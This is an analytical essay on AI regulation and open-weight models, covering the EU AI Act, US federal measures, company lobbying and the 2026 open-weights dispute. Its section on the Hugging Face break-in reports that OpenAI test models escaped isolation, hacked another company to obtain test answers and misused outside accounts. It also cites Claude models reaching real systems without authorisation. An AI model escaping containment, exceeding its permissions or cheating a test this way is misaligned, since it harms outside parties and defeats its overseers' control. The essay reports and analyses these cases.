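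The Act does not require a licence before release at either level, but some duties are hard to meet for a frontier-scale open model. A developer can secure its own servers, but there is little point in protecting the weights from theft after publishing them. The developer also cannot see most of what others do with their copies, so it may learn of a serious incident only from news reports.

The duty to reduce risk is the hardest to meet, because users can remove an open model's safeguards. The Commission can also order a developer to recall a model. Meta could take down its official download, but other people's copies would remain. A cautious developer might therefore keep its weights private because it can't be sure how the Commission will interpret the duty. The Act has no equivalent of SB 1047's explicit ban on risky releases, but it could put similar pressure on developers of very capable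 open models.

### The Commission's guidelines

In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), the European Commission explained how it would apply these rules. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they answered several practical questions for open developers.

A model does not qualify for the open-source exemption if its licence allows only research or non-commercial use, or requires a further licence above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a further licence, so even the smaller Llama 3.1 models would not qualify. The European Commission also ruled out models that people can use only on the developer's own paid or advertising-funded website. Developers may still sell optional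 support, and they may forbid especially dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate and does not single out particular groups.

The guidelines are more lenient for people who modify models. A fine-tuner normally takes on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. For the start-up's model, the threshold would be about 7 × 10^22 operations, or training on another 1.7 trillion tokens if the fine-tuner updated the whole model. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that computing power.

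Ng's small team would therefore usually stay under the EU threshold, though by a narrower margin than in California if it started from a small model. At the price implied by SB 1047's thresholds, $100 million for 10^26 operations, 7 × 10^22 operations would cost about $70,000, compared with SB 1047's final floor of $10 million for fine-tuners. Above the threshold, the EU duties are lighter because they cover only the modification and its data. If the original model posed systemic risk, however, the modified one does too, and the fine-tuner also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

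### Enforcement, and whether Europe relaxed the law

The AI Act's duties for models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year later. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can now demand information, test models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is hard on small developers, because even one with almost no revenue can be fined up to €15 million.

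Small open developers are unlikely to be the first targets of enforcement. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its compliance team and 38 in its safety team. A campaigner told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the first test of the new enforcement powers came in October, over incidents at AI laboratories.

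Companies that publish model weights have responded differently to the voluntary code of practice, which the Commission offers as a straightforward way to show compliance with the AI Act. Mistral signed it, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta did not. Mistral's signature suggests that at least one open-weight developer found the code acceptable, though it does not show how much compliance costs.

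In July 2025, Ng wrote in *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation* that European regulators had "relaxed some of the law's provisions" after passing the Act. They had not yet amended it. The first formal amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

Ng was right that the political mood had changed, but he was wrong that the Act had changed. He may have been thinking of a change that The Batch covered in *EU Loosens AI Regulations*, which described the EU as withdrawing "a provision" that let citizens sue AI companies. The Batch's *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* made clear that this was a proposal separate from the Act, the liability directive.

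The 2026 amendments only partly fit Ng's account. They postponed the duties for high-risk systems and banned additional practices, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They did not change Articles 51 and 53, including the 10^25 compute threshold. The EU therefore delayed the kind of rules on applications that Ng had praised in 2023 and kept the rules on models that he opposed.

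### Federal measures in the United States

None of the federal measures below prevented an American developer from publishing a model's weights.

| Measure | Outcome | Effect on open weights | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal licensing framework, September 2023 | Proposed, not enacted | Licences for advanced models, open or closed | Misuse and harm to consumers |
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Adopted, revoked January 2025 | Reports on models above 10^26 operations, open or closed | Mainly misuse; also rogue AI |
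| NTIA report, July 2024 | Advice to the president | Advised against restrictions for the time being | Misuse, weighed against benefits |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Adopted, dropped May 2025 | Exempted open weights from its export controls | Rivalry with China |
| Hawley's bill on Chinese AI, January 2025 | Proposed | Ban on importing Chinese AI | Rivalry with China |
| Trump's order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Adopted | No new duties for developers | Competitiveness |
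| Trump's executive order, June 2026 | Adopted | Voluntary sharing of models with the government | Misuse, especially hacking |
| Export controls on Claude models, June 2026 | Adopted, then lifted | None, since the models were closed | National security |
| Rule on remote access to chips, November 2026 | Adopted | Less computing power for Chinese developers | Rivalry with China |
| House chairs' report, November 2026 | Recommendation | Limits on government-related use of Chinese models | Security and rivalry with China |

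The licensing framework came closest to what Ng feared for American developers. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published it as a one-page outline. A company building a model like GPT-4 would have needed a licence from an independent body, with conditions such as testing before release. The outline had no exemption for open-weight models, which the senators already had in mind. Three months earlier, they had written to Meta about the leak of its first LLaMA model, which they feared would help people commit fraud and write malware.

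A licensing body could have refused permission for an open release. In September 2025 the same senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar the release of models trained with more than 10^26 operations unless their developers took part in a federal testing programme. Loss of control was among the bill's stated concerns, which makes it a clearer example than the 2023 framework of using fear of rogue AI to justify control over releases.

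President Biden's order of October 2023 told developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their training plans, their security for the weights and the results of safety tests. Its targets included models that could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and models that could evade human control. After reporting, a developer could publish the weights without permission. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as Computer Weekly noted.

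Biden's order, whose compute threshold Ng had criticised, also commissioned a study of open weights from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency assessed how much risk open weights added beyond that posed by closed models and other existing technology. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to keep gathering evidence so that it could act if the risks grew.

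Trump's December 2025 order targeted state laws, which worry Ng because each state can set different rules. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic* pointed out that the order sought preemption without a federal framework to replace those laws. An executive order cannot override state law by itself, so the administration has to rely on lawsuits, funding conditions or Congress. Preemption would relieve open developers of duties only where a state had imposed them, and California and New York had already removed the most demanding duties from their bills.

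The June 2026 order kept model sharing voluntary, though Ng wrote in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* that it could have been "very burdensome for model builders". Sharing a model before release could help an open developer, because officials might find a dangerous ability while the weights were still private.

The same month's export controls covered two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Ng wrote in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* that even Anthropic's foreign employees needed a licence. The Commerce Department's stated concern was national security, not open source.

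Export rules are poorly suited to open weights. US regulations generally leave published technology alone, and the AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 followed this practice and controlled only the weights of the most advanced closed models. But a control imposed before release could stop publication altogether, because posting weights online makes them available to foreigners everywhere. The June 2026 controls show how quickly the government can use this power.

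### Moves against Chinese open models

In 2023, Ng noticed that some people in Washington wanted to slow open source to keep it from America's adversaries. That rivalry became a leading reason for federal action, but by 2026 much of the worry was about Americans using Chinese models.

Senator Hawley's bill of January 2025, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China. If read broadly, the ban could make it a crime to download the weights of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The bill fits Ng's word "outlaw" better than any other federal proposal here, although it covered only models from one country and was unrelated to rogue AI.

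In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended a narrower limit that would bar Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs named Airbnb and DoorDash among the companies using such models and warned that removing the models later would take years. Their nonbinding report also called for more American open models, so they were objecting to Chinese suppliers rather than to open models in general.

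A rule on chips may do more to reduce the supply of open models. Since 19 November 2026, data centres have needed a US licence to supply Chinese companies with significant computing power from advanced AI chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Chinese company Moonshot, which publishes the weights of its Kimi models, expects the gap between major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to that computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). American users could still legally download Kimi, but they would wait longer for each new version.

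## Have lobbying companies or rogue AI done more to threaten open models?

In October 2023, Ng told the Australian Financial Review that large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source. Business Insider reported that he called the fear "a weapon for lobbyists" who wanted laws that would badly damage the open-source community. He named no company in these remarks, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that May comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

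SiliconANGLE reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had resigned from Google that spring, replied on Twitter that Ng was describing a "big-tech conspiracy" that did not fit his reason for leaving, which was "so that I could speak freely about the existential threat". Ng answered that he was not alleging a conspiracy and did not doubt Hinton's sincerity, but thought exaggerated fears were putting students off AI and helping the campaign for licensing. LeCun told Hinton that he and Yoshua Bengio were unintentionally helping companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open models.

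Hinton's resignation is good evidence that the fear was not just a sales tactic, though companies could still have made use of it. After the exchange, Ng's accusation was narrower and more plausible: sincere scientists raise the alarm, and companies exploit it to get rules that suit them. Those companies' requests to governments are documented.

### Licensing and SB 1047

Two large companies asked for AI licensing in 2023. On 16 May, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. Nine days later Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, proposed licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them.

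Altman also asked the senators not to burden small companies or open-source projects, and OpenAI wrote that month that work below a high capability threshold should need neither licences nor audits. Elon Musk replied to Ng with a similar distinction, saying the danger came from "giant supercomputer clusters" and not from "some startup in a garage". A high threshold would protect the start-up but not a company that wanted to publish the weights of a model as good as OpenAI's best. OpenAI had most reason to fear that kind of free competitor.

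The same companies also argued against regulation. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, which Time uncovered in June 2023, OpenAI said that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. This is close to Ng's distinction between the motor and the blender. Google told the US government that it preferred to rely on existing regulators and did not want a "Department of AI".

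SB 1047 was a better test, because it had a real chance of becoming law. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, though they should have supported it if they wanted strict safety rules to shut out open models. Meta objected that the bill would discourage open releases, while OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules for the most advanced models. Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported the bill.

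Anthropic's position was mixed. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill only if the legislature weakened it, for example by dropping the new regulator and letting the state act mainly after a disaster. The legislature made some of these changes in August. Amodei then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. Some of the changes Anthropic requested also helped open developers, which is hard to explain if it aimed to hurt them.

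OpenAI's and Google's opposition does not entirely clear them, because a company can want a federal licence it expects to obtain easily and still fight a state law that exposes it to lawsuits. But in the hardest legislative fight over open models until then, the largest closed developers other than Anthropic sided with Ng.

### Lobbying money and commercial interests

Lobbying disclosures are of limited help because companies must list the subjects they raised but not the positions they took. Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, according to Quartz (2026). Their combined spending was roughly double that of a year earlier. Much of this lobbying may have been unrelated to open models. Quartz listed cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement among the subjects, and Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI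 in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic's first-quarter filing covered the main issues in its dispute with the Pentagon.

The companies that favour open weights have plenty of money too. Meta, then the leading American publisher of open weights, spent more than $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, though that also covered many subjects. Ng leaves Meta out when he describes rich closed companies lobbying against a poor open-source community.

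Academic research supports part of Ng's account. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing what problems officials think about. Ng accuses companies of this. But the experts mainly worried that industry influence would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others, whereas Ng worries about rules that are too strict.

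People who dismiss extinction risk have commercial interests as well. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who shares Ng's view, runs a firm that invests in AI start-ups. Ng's AI Fund gains from cheap models, but in April 2024 he also joined the board of Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so he has interests on both sides. These interests, like the motives Ng attributes to others, don't show whether advanced AI is dangerous or whether licensing is a good idea.

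### The open-weights letter of July 2026

In June 2026, Ng wrote in The Batch that there had been "intense efforts" for years to lobby for AI laws that would achieve regulatory capture or suppress open source. The evidence for this was already stronger than in 2023, and it soon grew. Ahead of an August deadline for a federal framework on advanced models, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* that the two companies were lobbying to make lagging competitors such as Meta submit their models for government review as well. The two companies were also raising alarms about Chinese open models.

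Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on the same alliance on 22 July. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among critics who said that greater scrutiny of open weights could amount to regulatory capture. Some customers agreed, including Barry McCardel, who runs the software company Hex. According to Newcomer, he wrote that the pursuit of "bad faith regulatory capture" had been obvious. OpenAI denied that it opposed open models. Its spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness", but showed the need for a national system to evaluate new models quickly.

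The dispute was urgent because the administration was considering action against Chinese developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the White House could sanction them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). On 24 July, 25 organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Nvidia led the effort, and Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and Microsoft signed. Microsoft had called for licensing three years earlier.

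The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can recall them and modified copies are hard to trace. They argued against prohibition because defenders against AI-assisted hackers need models as capable as the attackers'. They also wrote that a few closed models would be "single points of failure", and that outsiders could not see when something went wrong with them.

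OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. By August, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* had more than 200 signatories, including Amazon, and Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that had declined to sign, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) noted. The letter opposed bans and early restrictions but did not reject safety testing, so OpenAI could sign it and still ask for government reviews. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described Altman as "trying to occupy both sides of the divide". Nvidia, meanwhile, sells chips to almost anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft rents out computers to run models on.

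### Amodei's reply, and whether testing amounts to a ban

On 27 July, Amodei published a statement on the website of Anthropic. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. Banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition, he noted, but it would not stop criminals or hostile governments. He asked for three other measures:

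- keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China
- a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one
- mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release.

He also disagreed with two of the letter's arguments, doubting that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He expected wide access to help attackers more in biology, because a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years to deploy.

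Critics fear that measures like these would restrict open models without banning them by name. Advocates of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could lead to "de facto restrictions", even on models whose developers had not copied anyone. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible, but warned that restricting access might favour large AI companies and would not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers.

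The testing proposal raises the same problem as SB 1047, because a model that is dangerous without its safeguards might pass if it were closed but could hardly pass if it were open. Compulsory testing would amount to a ban on releasing such a model openly. It would add expense and delay for a model that is harmless even without safeguards. Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, and he pointed to research that might make open weights safer. He wanted the seriousness of the risk to emerge from tests "rather than be decided in advance".

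Amodei's denial is accurate, but it does not answer the whole accusation. Anthropic has also proposed a regulator, modelled on the US aviation authority, that would screen advanced models before release. If the regulator could refuse permission, this would be the licensing that Ng attacked in 2023. LeCun exaggerated when he said that Anthropic was lobbying to make open source illegal, because its proposals would not restrict most open models. But they could block the release of the most capable ones, which compete with Anthropic's own products.

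Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed on how strict the rules should be. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. By October, a draft federal bill from Anthropic had leaked and was itself being criticized as too weak. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks current safety efforts are inadequate, wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that it was "not clearly superior to passing nothing", given how many state laws it would override. When weak federal rules replace strict state ones, the companies that have to follow them benefit most clearly, which is a kind of capture that Ng seldom discusses.

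### The break-in at Hugging Face

While the companies were arguing, Hugging Face, the main host of open-weight models, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack and had reduced their usual refusals for the test. They were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution.

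Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI said its models had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later softened its wording about the test solutions, referring only to apparent connections. OpenAI also found that the models had used accounts on four other online services without permission.

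Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets, and it confirmed that its published software was clean. If the agent had altered popular weights, people around the world could have downloaded corrupted copies without knowing it. The incident showed that a rogue AI could threaten open models directly by damaging the site where people download them, even if no government passed a law.

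Some experts reject the word "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, said in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it", by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety group Apollo Research, thought the word was fair if it meant that the model had acted far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that the model had developed malicious goals. He added that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the task.

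Hobbhahn is right by the definition used here. OpenAI gave the models the final goal of solving the test, but it did not intend or permit the goal they adopted along the way, which was to break into another company. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes similar behaviour in four tests, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems after being told, wrongly, that they were in a simulation.

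The investigation also fits Ng's claim that openness helps defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. A ban on Chinese models would have removed that tool. The company cautioned that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

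### The first step of Ng's estimate

Ng's Senate estimate began with a 0.1% chance that a leading AI system would adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity, partly because AI systems already know that people want them to obey the law. The break-in weakens that reason. A model skilled enough to hack Hugging Face could very probably have explained that doing so was illegal, so knowing what people want was not enough to make it comply. However, OpenAI had deliberately loosened the models' restraints, so the case is a poor guide to how often released products would do the same.

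The incident does not provide a better number. The models were trying to pass a test, and nothing in either company's account suggests they meant to harm anyone. To go from cheating to extermination, a model would need a far more extreme goal, or a task that led it to treat human lives as an obstacle. The incident also provides little evidence about Ng's third step, in which a rogue system gains the means to kill everyone.

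A review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is more directly relevant to the estimate. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or to training that had given the models good goals. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

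The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions while Anthropic checked it.

Like Ng, METR judges the present danger to be low, but its reason is less reassuring. Ng's total is low because he considers all three steps unlikely. METR's judgement rests mostly on something like the third step, since a model with limited abilities can do only limited damage. That protection shrinks as models improve. On the first step, METR could not confidently rule out bad goals from the evidence, so Ng's 0.1% is a guess, as a much higher figure would be.

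### Calls for limits after the break-in

The pressure on open models in July 2026 came mostly from rivalry with China and complaints about distillation, and it began before anyone knew that OpenAI's models were behind the break-in. Amodei did not mention the incident when he argued for testing open weights. Most of the demands that followed the break-in were directed at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives were pressing the company to explain what had happened, and experts told Stokel-Walker that it should have isolated and monitored the test better. That month, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed a petition for tools to slow development of the most advanced AI, whether or not its weights were open, if it began to escape human control.

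Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, responded to the break-in by saying that AI safety would not come from "any single company working in secret", and called for every defender to have broad access to AI. Ng would have feared the opposite conclusion. The facts supported Delangue in one respect, because no rule about publishing weights could have prevented the break-in. The models were closed, and it happened during a test inside the company.

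Supporters of limits can still base an argument on the incident. Amodei wrote that distillation could bring Chinese models within a few months of the American frontier. If a developer then published weights with the same hacking ability, any user could reduce the model's refusals, as OpenAI did for its test. The danger would come from a careless or malicious person, so the argument would hold even if no AI ever went rogue.
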